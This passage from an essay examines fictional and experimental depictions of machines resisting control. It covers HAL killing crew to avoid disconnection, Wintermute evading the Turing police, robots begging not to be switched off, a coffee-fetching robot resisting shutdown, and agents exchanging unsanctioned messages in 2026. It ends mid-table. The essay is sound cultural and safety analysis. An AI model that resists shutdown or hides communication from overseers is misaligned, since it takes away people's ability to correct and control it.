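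Sledge faced a dilemma: any way of correcting a machine also lets the wrong person misuse it, and a safeguard that stops a warlord will also stop a repentant inventor. Williamson makes the dilemma look more hopeless than it has to be, because Sledge made the rule permanent before seeing how it worked in a single town. But the story's strength comes from something more personal. Williamson wrote it amid fear of the atomic bomb, and later traced its mood to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. The humanoids are similarly hard to hate because everything they do is for somebody's good.

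### HAL's secret

An off switch should still work when the rules turn out to be wrong, if someone can reach it. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, the computer HAL runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman and Poole find nothing wrong with it, and mission control tells them that, according to an identical computer on Earth, HAL has made a mistake. The two men shut themselves in a small pod where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting him, but he reads their lips through the window.

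HAL kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three men in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and disconnects him, but by then four people have died. HAL operates nearly everything the crew depend on, so he can find out about their plan to disconnect him and act to stop it. The people who try to shut down Colossus and unplug Skynet have the same problem.

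The film never states why HAL turns on the crew, though it gives a hint. Just before reporting the fault, HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission. A recorded message that plays after the disconnection reveals that HAL knew the mission's real purpose all along, which was to follow a signal that an alien object had sent towards Jupiter. The officials in charge had kept this from Bowman and Poole.

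Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, explains HAL's behavior more fully in his novel *2001* (1968). HAL's designers built him to process information without distorting or concealing it, but his superiors ordered him to conceal the most important fact about the voyage from the people he worked with. He starts making mistakes. He also tries to break the link with Earth, which monitors his performance, though he wouldn't admit this even to himself. Then he learns that the crew may disconnect him. Because he has never slept, he doesn't know that one can wake up again, and he takes disconnection to mean death.

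Speedy's conflict leaves him running in circles, but HAL can resolve his by killing everyone on board, since he could then complete the mission without lying to anybody. Clarke's explanation is persuasive about HAL's errors, because HAL can't obey both an order to be open and an order to keep a secret. It is less persuasive about the murders. Keeping a secret from colleagues doesn't usually lead to killing them, so Clarke needs HAL's fear of disconnection to explain why he does.

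Kubrick films the disconnection slowly. Bowman floats into a small red room and releases HAL's memory modules one at a time. HAL first tries to reason with him, admitting to some poor decisions, promising to do better and suggesting that Bowman sit down and take a stress pill. Then HAL says that he is afraid and can feel his mind going. Finally he introduces himself as he did when he was new, and sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly until he stops. The film spends much longer on his death than on those of the three hibernating men he killed, who never wake or speak. The audience sees only lines going flat on a screen as they die.

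### Switching off a robot that objects

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, ask whether Bowman murdered HAL, even if in self-defence, or only carried out necessary maintenance. They recreated part of the scene in a laboratory. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the help of iCat, a tabletop robot with a movable face. The participants knew that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality for good. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed like HAL's as they turned the dial.

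All 38 people whose results Bartneck and colleagues analysed switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been clever and agreeable during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The four groups had only 8 to 11 people each, so these averages are imprecise. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of begging.

A later German experiment did test this. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, analysed the behaviour of 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. An experimenter secretly controlled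 it from another room. A voice over the loudspeakers then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot cried out to 43 of them not to do it, saying it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

Thirteen of those 43 people (30 per cent) left the robot on, compared with one of the other 42 (about 2 per cent). Among the people who switched it off, those who had heard the objection waited 10.0 seconds on average, and the others waited 4.7.

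The robot's manner made no significant difference to how many people left it on, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty version to be harder to switch off. People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly objected, taking an average of 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst contradicted people's impression of the businesslike robot, and that people needed time to make sense of it. This is plausible, but waiting times in that group varied so much that a few very slow participants may account for much of the average.

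Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they did so because they felt sorry for it, and six because they didn't want to act against its will. Three thought they had a free choice, two wanted to see whether the robot would go on talking, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. People with very negative attitudes to robots took about as long to switch it off whether it objected or not.

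The comparison between the two groups is good evidence that the robot's objection changed what people did, but it doesn't show that fear was the important part. The robot said it was scared when it asked people to stop, and no group heard it object for a practical reason, such as having a file to save. The participants probably also guessed that someone was watching them. They had no strong reason to switch the robot off, because it was harmless and the voice had only offered them the option.

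Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, removed that last doubt by clearly telling 106 Hungarian students in advance to switch Nao off after a shared task. When the students went to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five, a third, left it on. It made no significant difference whether the student had been the robot's equal or its supervisor. Every student heard the plea, so the experiment has no baseline, but the share of refusals was nearly the same as in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment. It is hard to say why nobody refused in the iCat experiment, where the robot supposedly lost its personality for ever. The iCat had no humanlike body, and with only 38 people the result may partly be chance.

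A robot's shutdown can look like a death even if the robot never speaks. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over and seemed to take an interest. Each student then switched the arm off. For half of them, all its motors cut out at once, as they normally would, and it collapsed. For the other half, it first folded slowly in on itself, as if falling asleep. Of the 20 students who saw the ordinary shutdown, 17 described the experience in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only 3 of the 20 who saw the slow one did so, and most of the rest said that the arm was resting or going to sleep.

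Words are weaker evidence than actions here, since people also say their phone has died when they are merely annoyed. The researchers had also designed the arm's movements to seem attentive. But some students described feelings. One called the collapse tragic, and another said the robot looked helpless.

### Why disconnecting HAL looks like killing

The experiments help to explain the effect of HAL's last scene. Switching off a machine normally means that a job is finished. Once the machine says that it is afraid, switching it off becomes an act against somebody's will, and a fair number of people refuse to do it even to a small plastic robot they met ten minutes earlier. HAL's shutdown is as gradual as the folding arm's, but it isn't restful, because he describes what he is losing as it happens.

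Viewers are also in the participants' position rather than Bowman's. Nao had hurt nobody and the students lost nothing by leaving it on, so they could sympathize with it at no risk. People in a cinema are safe from HAL too. Bowman is alone with a computer that has just killed four people and tried to kill him. None of these experiments put anyone in a situation like that, so we shouldn't conclude that a third of astronauts would leave HAL running.

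HAL's plea could work just as well if he felt nothing, as the lines that experimenters wrote for Nao worked on some of the students. An off switch that a person must choose to use is therefore less reliable if the machine can talk. But Bowman, like the humans who fight Skynet, is right to shut the machine down even if it is conscious, because he has no other way to survive.

### The Turing police

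In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an official authority named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing enforces a limit on the intelligence of AIs. Companies may own AIs, and an AI may even hold limited citizenship. One character says that every AI has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead. The wealthy Tessier-Ashpool family owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, which would far exceed the limit if they merged. A password helps keep them apart. Someone has to speak it at a terminal in the family's home in orbit, and Wintermute is unable to know it.

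Like Ava in her locked room, Wintermute needs help from people on the other side of the barrier. It recruits Case, a hacker, pays to repair his damaged nerves, and has sacs of poison placed in his blood vessels to make sure he finishes the job. Three Turing agents catch him and accuse him of caring nothing for his own species. Wintermute kills all three using machines in the park around them. Case and his partner Molly eventually get a member of the family to say the password.

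Marie-France Tessier, one of the family's founders, gave Wintermute the urge to merge before she died. The police are watching the machine, although its owner was the one who planned to break the law. Readers can easily believe this because they know of rich companies that stay ahead of their regulators. The plot would need few changes if the family were hiding a banned weapon instead.

Gibson's ending is also unusually calm, with no missile launches. The merged AI tells Case that things haven't really changed, and it has found another of its kind in a different star system. The novel shows containment failing but doesn't establish that containment was necessary, although the deaths of three agents suggest that the police had some reason to worry.

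### Dune, where the ban holds

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* described a country that destroyed its machines, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) extends the idea to a whole galaxy. Some ten thousand years before the story begins, people got rid of computers, thinking machines and conscious robots in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that probably alludes to Butler. They also adopted a religious commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

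In *Dune*, an old woman from a powerful sisterhood tells the young hero, Paul, that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". Readers often assume that the machines had rebelled, but the masters in her account were human.

The robot war comes from *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), a prequel that Herbert's son Brian wrote with Kevin J. Anderson after Herbert's death. In this version a computer mind called Omnius rules most of humanity, and the revolt begins when a robot kills a small child. The war is a familiar one between humans and machines, but the prequel keeps a trace of the older idea. The machines' first masters were human tyrants, and one of them gave the computer so much control that it could take over.

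The two versions support different conclusions about a ban. Destroying Omnius solves the problem if Omnius is the cause, but if the cause is people who use machines to rule others, a ban only takes away one of their tools. Even with the ban, the empire in *Dune* has an emperor, noble houses with private armies, and slaves.

The ban mostly works. The planet Ix builds devices that come close to breaking it, but nobody in the novel has anything like a computer. The ban may last because it is a religious taboo that almost everyone shares, so it doesn't depend on a few agents catching the right hacker. But people have to do without computers. Some, called Mentats, train from childhood to do the calculations that computers used to do, which makes them more like machines. Starship pilots navigate with the help of the spice, a drug that comes from only one planet, and the noble houses fight over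 that planet.

### What a failed safeguard is evidence of

Herbert wanted to write about a distant future full of remarkable people, and computers would have made that harder, so his ban had to hold. Writers who want a dangerous machine need the attempts to control it to fail. If Bowman and Poole had easily disconnected HAL, *2001: A Space Odyssey* would have lost much of its plot.

So the many stories in which containment fails prove no more about real machines than the many broken pacts do. The reasoning can be put as a rule for updating odds. Let F be the chance that a story shows containment failing if real containment usually fails, and W the chance that it does so if real containment usually works. Each story that shows a failure should then change a reader's odds by a factor of F/W:

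new odds = old odds × F/W.

If writers make containment fail in 95 stories out of 100 whether or not it would work in reality, then F/W is 0.95/0.95, or 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 a hundred times leaves them unchanged, so someone who has seen a hundred such films should be no more pessimistic about containment than someone who has seen none.

A single story can still be informative if it describes a weakness that readers can check for themselves. Two drives of similar strength can cancel out, as in Asimov's story, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on Mercury or the selenium. An engineer could check a real set of rules for pairs that conflict, as HAL's orders did, or ask who could correct a rule if it turned out like the Prime Directive. Like a counterexample in mathematics, one such story is enough to show that a safeguard isn't perfect, however rare the failure is.

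But the writer chooses both the flaw and the safeguard, and tends to choose a safeguard with no backup. Nobody tests Speedy near a mild danger before sending him into a serious one. HAL's superiors give him a secret and control of the air supply at the same time, with nobody on board who knows about the conflict. So a story can show that a weakness is possible without showing that it is likely or hard to fix.

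Some repairs are simple. Speedy needed a firmer order. In *2010* (1984), the film of Clarke's sequel, HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, has switched him back on, and a new crew needs him to fire his ship's engines so that they can escape from Jupiter. HAL will probably be destroyed, and the crew fear he will refuse if he finds out. With minutes left, Chandra tells him the truth, and HAL thanks him and fires the engines.

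## What the rebelling machine stands for

Literary critics often ask what a rebelling machine stands for, while an engineer can treat HAL's conflicting orders as a fault in a control system. The critics' suggestions include slaves, workers, military commands and resentful children. Herman Melville's story "The Bell-Tower" (1855) shows how hard it can be to choose. Bannadonna, a Renaissance architect, builds a mechanical figure to strike the hours on a huge bell. He is bending over the bell to retouch an engraving when one o'clock comes, and the figure rolls forward on time and hits him instead. "So the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord," Melville writes, "but, in obedience, slew him." In the next sentence he calls them creator and creature.

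A rough test of any interpretation is to replace the machine with whatever it supposedly stands for and see how much of the plot still works. Calling the figure that kills the architect Bannadonna a slave fits Melville's words, but it doesn't fit the way Bannadonna dies. A human slave might well have killed him, but the slave would have seen his head in front of the bell, and so would have had to decide to do it.

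### Slaves

An essay in the journal Glass Bead traces stories of robot revolt to nineteenth-century fears of slave reprisals and mentions Melville's story "The Bell-Tower" as an early example. Melville published it six years before the American Civil War, and its epigraph likens the forces under human control to enslaved Black people who serve sullenly and plot revenge.

Kevin LaGrandeur, a literary scholar, calls such machines artificial slaves and finds them in literature long before robots. In his book on the artificial servants of Renaissance literature, he describes a paradox in which the servant brings joy by extending its master's powers but also threatens to displace him. In *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave*, LaGrandeur (2012) connects the old wish for mastery with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, and warns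 that mastery is tenuous.

*Blade Runner* supplies the best textual evidence that the rebelling machine stands for a slave. The opening titles state that replicants did slave labour on other planets and that some of them mutinied. While Deckard hangs from a rooftop, Roy Batty tells him that being a slave means living in fear. Dick's novel is blunter, with a television advertisement that promises emigrants an android servant and fondly recalls the South before the Civil War.

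Dihal concludes in *Enslaved Minds* that if human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be right to do so too. One of her examples is Jo Walton's Thessaly trilogy, in which the goddess Athena founds Plato's ideal city and brings in robots to do the heavy work. Socrates asks the robots whether they like doing it, and one of them answers by planting bulbs that spell out words when they come up. The citizens then have to argue about what they owe the robots.

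The origin of the word "robot" is weaker evidence of what the rebelling machine stands for than critics tend to assume. The word comes from *robota*, the forced labor that serfs in Bohemia owed their landlords until the Habsburgs abolished it in 1848, so it fits an interpretation about class just as well.

Comparing robots to slaves has a more serious problem. Čapek's robots want nothing until Dr. Gall alters some of them, but enslaved people resented slavery without anyone altering them. A story in which servants acquire a will through an upgrade or a malfunction preserves the slaveholder's fantasy that ordinary servants have no will. The comparison also fits some machines badly. HAL has colleagues and gives television interviews, and Williamson's humanoids end up ruling the people they serve.

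People who see the rebelling machines as slaves can still disagree about whether to fear the revolt. Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, starts from "Clear", a 1983 dance track by the Detroit duo Cybotron, which celebrates machines taking over and erasing "man". Someone who identifies with the slaves may welcome that prospect. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* discusses Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020), which reverses the comparison by making sentient machines part of the system that oppresses people.

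### Workers and strike-breakers

In January 1950, *Time* magazine put an early American computer on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. A few months later, as Nautilus recounts, the Soviet editor Boris Agapov mocked the capitalists' "sweet dream" of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots. In this interpretation, the machine matters because its owners could use it to replace human soldiers, who could refuse to fight for their employers' class.

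The Soviet film *Loss of Sensation* (1935) had already told such a story. An engineer in a capitalist country invents robots to spare workers from drudgery, but his own working-class family rejects him, and the owners send the robots against strikers. The workers then seize the controls and turn the robots on the army. David Christopher examines in the *MOSF Journal of Science Fiction* (2016) how the film escaped Stalin's censors, which presumably was easier because its villains were capitalists.

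Other stories cast the robot as the worker rather than the worker's replacement. Reactor, a science fiction magazine, describes the replicants as rebels against a corporate system and compares them with the hero of Martha Wells's Murderbot stories, a security android that a company built and rented out. Murderbot has disabled the device that forces it to obey, so it could go on a killing spree, but it mostly watches television serials and hopes to be left alone.

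A critic has to decide whether a robot stands for employers' fear that their workers will rebel or workers' fear that a machine will make them redundant. *R.U.R.* contains both fears, since American workers smash the robots and the robots later form a union. Neither fear has much to do with Ava, who has no job, or with Skynet, which attacks employers and workers alike.

### White machines

White actors play all the replicants in *Blade Runner*, which is odd if the uprising is a slave revolt. Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), find the same pattern in the Terminator, Ava and the voice of HAL. They also ran two Google image searches in April 2020, in which the humanlike machines were overwhelmingly white in colour, features or both.

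Cave and Dihal think AI is portrayed as White partly because White filmmakers model it on themselves. But they point out that the same industry has made aliens non-White, such as Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, whom his creators modelled on East Asian stereotypes. They therefore propose that writers and designers also picture AI as White because their culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people. They argue that White audiences cannot imagine Black machines surpassing them, so even a revolt modelled on slavery gets White rebels, who look like worthy opponents. They also suggest that a White robot servant may let a White household enjoy its leisure without having people of colour around.

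A 1931 robot fits this account rather well. Glass Bead reproduces a photograph of "Rastus Robot, the mechanical negro", with its developer re-enacting William Tell's shooting of an apple off someone's head. The robot's makers could picture a Black machine as a servant and a target.

The film evidence is weaker. Hollywood gave most of its leading roles to White actors anyway, so a list of White androids proves little by itself. A better test would compare the share of White actors among AI characters with their share among human and alien characters in the same films. The two also say that only recent series such as *Westworld* have a mixed cast of androids. But in that series a Black actress, Thandiwe Newton, plays Maeve, an android who outwits nearly everyone, so by 2016 White audiences could evidently imagine a Black android outwitting people.

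Experiments show that people assign race to machines. Cave and Dihal report one in which researchers recoloured pictures of the Nao robot, and 53 to 70 per cent of participants gave it the race its colour suggested. In a shooting game, participants showed much the same bias against robots coloured to look Black as against Black people. Neither result explains casting decisions.

Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not oppression. This is true but doesn't answer Cave and Dihal, who are writing about how people portray AI. The philosopher Shelley Park makes a more useful objection in *More than Skin Deep* (2021). She argues that gender and other variables complicate an explanation based on race, and that hiring more diverse people would not undo a White way of framing the machines. Ava supports her point about gender,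 because the film depends at least as much on Ava being a woman as on her race. Race explains least about machines with no face and little voice, such as the computer in *WarGames*.

### Command systems and makers

Colossus, Skynet and the computer in *WarGames* all control nuclear missiles, and many critics treat them as exaggerations of real Cold War command systems. Fear of such systems had a factual basis. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens at the headquarters of North American air defence, and officers spent several minutes finding out whether a Soviet attack was under way. *WarGames*, in which a computer's game appears on similar screens, came out less than four years later.

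According to this interpretation, the machine stands for a procedure. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy best if nobody can call it off, so each government has a reason to build something it can't stop. Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), released four years before *2001*, shows this with a doomsday device that has no mind. In *Terminator 2* (1991), which came out as the Cold War was ending, John Connor asks why Skynet would attack Russia when the Russians are now friends. The friendship doesn't prevent the war because the weapons are still there.

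LaGrandeur extends the military interpretation to AI research. Because armed forces funded so much of it, he expected the first truly intelligent servant to come from the search for automated weapons. That looks doubtful now that commercial companies build the most capable systems. The Cold War also can't explain the revolt of Čapek's robots, which he wrote twenty-five years before the first atomic bomb.

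The rivalry between creator and creature is older than stories about AI, and *Frankenstein* is the model for it. *AI narratives* (2020), edited by Cave, Dihal and Sarah Dillon, includes a chapter by Beth Singler on AI as a child. In *Blade Runner*, the designer Tyrell greets Roy Batty as the prodigal son. Interpreting the rebellion as a labour dispute doesn't easily explain why Batty kisses Tyrell and then crushes his skull. But every machine has a maker, so a critic can apply the creator-and-creature interpretation to almost any story, even where it fits poorly. HAL kills men who had no part in designing him and cooperates with Dr Chandra, who did, while Skynet never shows any interest in its creator, Miles Dyson.

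### Taking the machine literally

The remaining possibility is that a story about losing control of a capable machine should be read literally. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, treats popular films as cautionary tales of what may happen when AI surpasses human intelligence. In her view, *The Terminator* warns of military AI and *Minority Report* (2002) warns of predictive policing. The second example shows that people sometimes apply the idea loosely, because the predictions in that film come from three psychics rather than AI.

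Melville's bell-ringer is better evidence for a literal interpretation. It does what it was designed to do, at the right time, and its maker dies because he is in the wrong place. The computer in *WarGames* is similar. But a literal interpretation doesn't explain well why so many of these machines resemble people, since a warning about a powerful control system doesn't require Ava's face or the family photographs that replicants collect.

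Isabella Hermann, a German political scientist who specializes in science fiction, says films give robots human faces because the drama needs them. In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), written for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, she argues that films about robots are about us. She says audiences enjoy disaster as a spectacle and respond to an ancient wish to make an artificial human and to the fear that it will destroy them. She finds this wish and fear in *Frankenstein* and in the Jewish legend of the golem, a clay figure brought to life. Filmmakers, she adds, also use robots to represent people whom society treats as outsiders. Hermann reads *The Terminator* as expressing a longing for a saviour and *Ex Machina* as the story of a woman's emancipation. Her *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020) likewise treats *Ex Machina* as a drama of suppression and deception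 in a male-dominated world.

Stories like these work only if the machines have human motives or nearly magical powers, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could build them. Hermann complains that people then mistake the characters for forecasts. Real AI, as she described it in 2018, is a technical tool that translates texts, helps to detect cancer and sorts job applicants. It learns from records of what people have done, so it can repeat past injustices. Her main example is predictive policing in the United States, which directs police attention to groups with more recorded crime in the past, mostly African Americans. The system does this without having any motives. Someone who expects dangerous AI to have red eyes may never worry about a program that scores people, discriminates between them or monitors them.

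Heffernan (2023) argues in *Orga is not Mecha* that reading fiction literally does damage and that the idea of AI as an existential risk came from fiction. Even if it did, the idea could still be true, since submarines also appeared in novels before they worked well.

Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, interprets Skynet as a metaphor for totalitarian government, under which opposition is impossible. She notes that a 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaced the novel's human rulers with an AI, and suspects that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would replace the court with one too. But she also writes that fictional AI can address real fears of uncontrolled technology. The metaphor works because people may be unable to inspect or appeal the decisions of either an AI or an unaccountable court. If the two are similar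 enough for the AI to stand for the court, we may also learn something about the AI from a story about the court. Walton, who rejects much of this optimism, calls it a fairly common view in science fiction studies that such stories both test fears about technology and concern many other things.

The literal argument doesn't require machines to be like humans, either. Russell's coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off without feeling anything, and the OpenAI agents that exchanged unsanctioned messages in July 2026 did not have to be conscious to do it. Hermann's criticism is a good reason to ignore Ava's charm when thinking about real systems, but it doesn't answer people who never mentioned Ava. Hermann's description of AI as a tool for narrow tasks is also dated, though her point about biased records still holds.

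The claim about distraction concerns how people divide their attention, which Hermann does not measure. Fiction can also draw attention to surveillance, as *Minority Report* probably did, even though its plot relies on psychics. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, accept that there is a gap between killer robots and the likely near future. They interviewed technologists and writers and led an analysis of nearly a hundred recent works of science fiction, looking for themes that policymakers could use. They evidently think the remedy for a misleading story is to read more widely.

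### Does Japan love robots?

Nearly all these arguments rest on English-language stories. In Research Comms' *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal says that a few Hollywood films shape British expectations of AI, and that such stories spread abroad with the technology. She and Cave edited *Imagining AI* (2023) to show other ways people have imagined AI. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the book came out of a project that ran from 2018 to 2022 and whose funders included DeepMind.

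Japan is the usual counterexample to Western fear of robots. Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy* (1952 to 1968) begins like *Frankenstein*. Dr Tenma builds a robot to replace his dead son, turns against it because it doesn't grow, and sells it to a circus. Unlike Frankenstein's creature, the robot takes no revenge. A kinder professor looks after it, and it becomes a hero that protects both humans and robots. A popular explanation is that in Shinto both objects and people have spirits, so Japanese audiences don't find a machine with feelings sinister.

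However, "Japan loves robots" is itself a stereotype, and Tezuka's own work weakens it. In his *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being leads other robots in a revolt against humans. In "The Blue Knight", a mid-1960s *Astro Boy* story, mistreated robots found their own country, as robots later do in "The Second Renaissance", and Astro Boy takes their side. In the "Future" volume of his *Phoenix* series (1967 to 1968), the rulers of underground cities follow the advice of computers. Two of the computers disagree and neither gives way, leading to a nuclear war that destroys every city. It is as clear a Cold War machine story as *Colossus*, which appeared in English at about the same time.

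Naoki Urasawa's manga *Pluto* (2003 to 2009) retells another *Astro Boy* story as a murder mystery. Someone is destroying the world's most powerful robots and killing people connected with a wartime weapons inspection. Gesicht, a robot detective, traces the murders to a superpower's invasion of a Persian kingdom that supposedly had robots of mass destruction, a clear allusion to the Iraq War. The killer robot had wanted to grow flowers in the desert until his maker, whose family died in the war, filled him with hatred. Gesicht also learns that he once killed a man to avenge a murdered child, and that his superiors erased the memory.

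None of the familiar interpretations quite covers this. The robot Pluto is a creature who kills on behalf of his creator, and the hatred is originally human. Urasawa's robots become dangerous by becoming more like people, which is close to what Radius says at the end of *R.U.R.*

Attitudes outside fiction don't fit the stereotype neatly either. In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university using a test of automatic associations. Both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. The stereotype can also be useful, for instance to a company that wants to sell a companion robot as distinctively Japanese. In *Imagining AI*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White write about Japanese robots "with heart" under a subtitle that refers to the politics of cultural difference.

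### Soviet and Chinese machines

The Appendix's *Friendly Robots of the Soviet Union* (2014) quotes a 1959 guidebook to a Moscow park that describes an aluminium robot greeting visitors. The robot said it couldn't do much yet except turn around, walk and talk. In later Soviet children's films, such robots had feelings. Serada's *What Would Make a Robot Sad?* discusses Werther, a robot in the television series *Visitor from the Future* (1985), who works as a janitor and keeps the inventory at a research institute in 2084. His human colleagues call him a bureaucrat because he wants them to follow the rules. He writes poems to his superior, complains that nobody needs him and wonders whether to quit. He eventually sacrifices himself to help some children escape from space pirates.

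Serada compares Werther with Marvin, the British robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has a brain the size of a planet and gets orders to pick up a piece of paper. Serada argues that both robots mirror the human fear of losing one's job and purpose to machines. This interpretation fits only loosely, because both robots have jobs. They lack work worthy of their abilities, which many employees complained about before automation.

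Soviet writers also imagined dangerous machines. In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor releases small metal crabs that build copies of themselves out of any metal they can find, hoping that competition will produce a better weapon. When the metal runs out, the crabs attack one another, and one finally kills him for his metal teeth. They have no grievance and very little intelligence, so the story is easier to take literally than to interpret as a slave revolt. In the film *Planet of the Storms* (1962), an American robot called John carries two men through lava and then tries to drop them to save himself. Serada describes John as a caricature who defends capitalism.

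The contrast in science fiction between good Soviet machines and bad capitalist ones reflects what editors and studios would approve more than what people feared. Real machines did not suddenly become more threatening when the Soviet Union collapsed, but *Non-Technological Narratives about Technology in Russian Science Fiction* finds that writers then turned to dystopias as well as utopias.

China has one of the oldest stories of a misbehaving machine. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, a craftsman shows King Mu a mechanical man that sings and dances, then winks at the king's concubines. The king, jealous rather than frightened for his kingdom, wants to execute the craftsman. The craftsman saves himself by taking the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue, and the king is delighted once he understands the device.

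Chinese writers of the early 1960s mostly presented machines as useful science. *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024) shows how they drew on cybernetics and imagined information passing freely between people and machines. Xiao Jianheng mentions cybernetics by name in his story about a strange robot dog. Wei Yahua was more sceptical in a 1981 story about a man with a perfectly obedient robot wife. Like Melville's figure, she does harm by obeying when she burns her husband's research papers because he carelessly told her to.

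Nummi, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, thinks that newer stories could offer the rest of the world alternative ways of imagining AI. One of her examples is Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy", in which robots keep a depressed woman company while a parallel story has Alan Turing talking to a machine. But the most widely seen Chinese AI is probably MOSS, from the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), which has a red eye like HAL's. MOSS runs a space station, and when the Earth seems certain to be destroyed, it prepares to leave with a store of human embryos. When an astronaut tries to stop it, MOSS insists, truthfully, that it has never defected and is only carrying out the world government's orders, which the astronaut is rebelling against. In the sequel (2023), MOSS announces that the best way to preserve human civilization is to destroy humanity.

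### How universal is the fear?

Stories of dangerous machines come from every country in this comparison, but they do not by themselves show that people everywhere fear rebellion, because the stories are not independent of one another. *R.U.R.* reached a Tokyo stage in 1924, and Alexei Tolstoy published a Russian adaptation the same year. The robots in *Loss of Sensation* even have the letters R.U.R. on their chests, and MOSS's red eye comes from Kubrick. One plot's success in four countries does not show that four cultures would each have invented it. The *Liezi* is independent of Čapek, and its machine flirts but does not rebel.

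Stories about friendly robots are also weak evidence that some nations are unafraid of machines. Soviet and Chinese authorities favoured optimistic stories, and Tezuka wrote *Astro Boy* for boys' magazines. Translators and distributors also decide which foreign stories English-speaking critics see, and they may choose the ones that seem most foreign.

The variation does rule out the strongest claim, that anyone who imagines an intelligent machine will imagine it turning on its makers. Werther wants to quit, and Astro Boy forgives a father who sold him. Dihal's view fits the evidence better. According to the summary of a talk at Imperial College London, Dihal holds that people in many cultures give intelligent machines bodies, but that ideas about a machine's proper place in society depend heavily on national and cultural context. A writer who thinks of the machine as a servant will worry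 about revolt, while one who thinks of it as a colleague may worry about whether it is happy at work. The trouble that recurs most widely is that people get what they asked for, as Bannadonna, Wei's husband and the inventor on Dneprov's island all do. That theme is older than rebellion and doesn't depend on it.

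## What people believe about machine minds and control

Surveys, unlike stories, can show how many people expect machines to have minds or fear losing control of them, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the autumn of 2026, 33 per cent of Americans told one pollster that there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction, while 73 per cent told another that they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Both figures can be right, but neither shows whether people were thinking of conscious machines in revolt.

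### Experience and agency

People judge minds on more than one dimension. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare thirteen characters in pairs, including a baby, a family dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered either one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the visitor liked more. About 2,000 people completed 2,399 surveys. They were volunteers, 30 years old on average and most often white, female and Christian, so they don't represent any country.

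Gray and colleagues then looked at which capacities people tended to attribute to the same characters, and found two groups. The first, experience, contains hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six others. The second, agency, contains self-control, memory, planning, thought and three others. People gave God much agency and little experience, which would also be a fair description of Colossus.

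Visitors also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. Their answers followed agency closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and experience only weakly (0.22). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers followed experience closely (0.85) and agency only weakly (0.26). So an audience that watches HAL plan his murders will blame him, but when he says he is afraid, they may also find it hard to watch Bowman disconnect him.

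These correlations come from the average scores of thirteen characters, only one of them a machine. They show how people distinguish between characters as different as a frog and a god, and may not describe how any one person thinks about minds. Gray and colleagues also didn't ask which characters people would fear.

### What people think machines feel

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and to 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and all of them estimated the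 chance that none ever would. The table gives the median answers.

| | Already in 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
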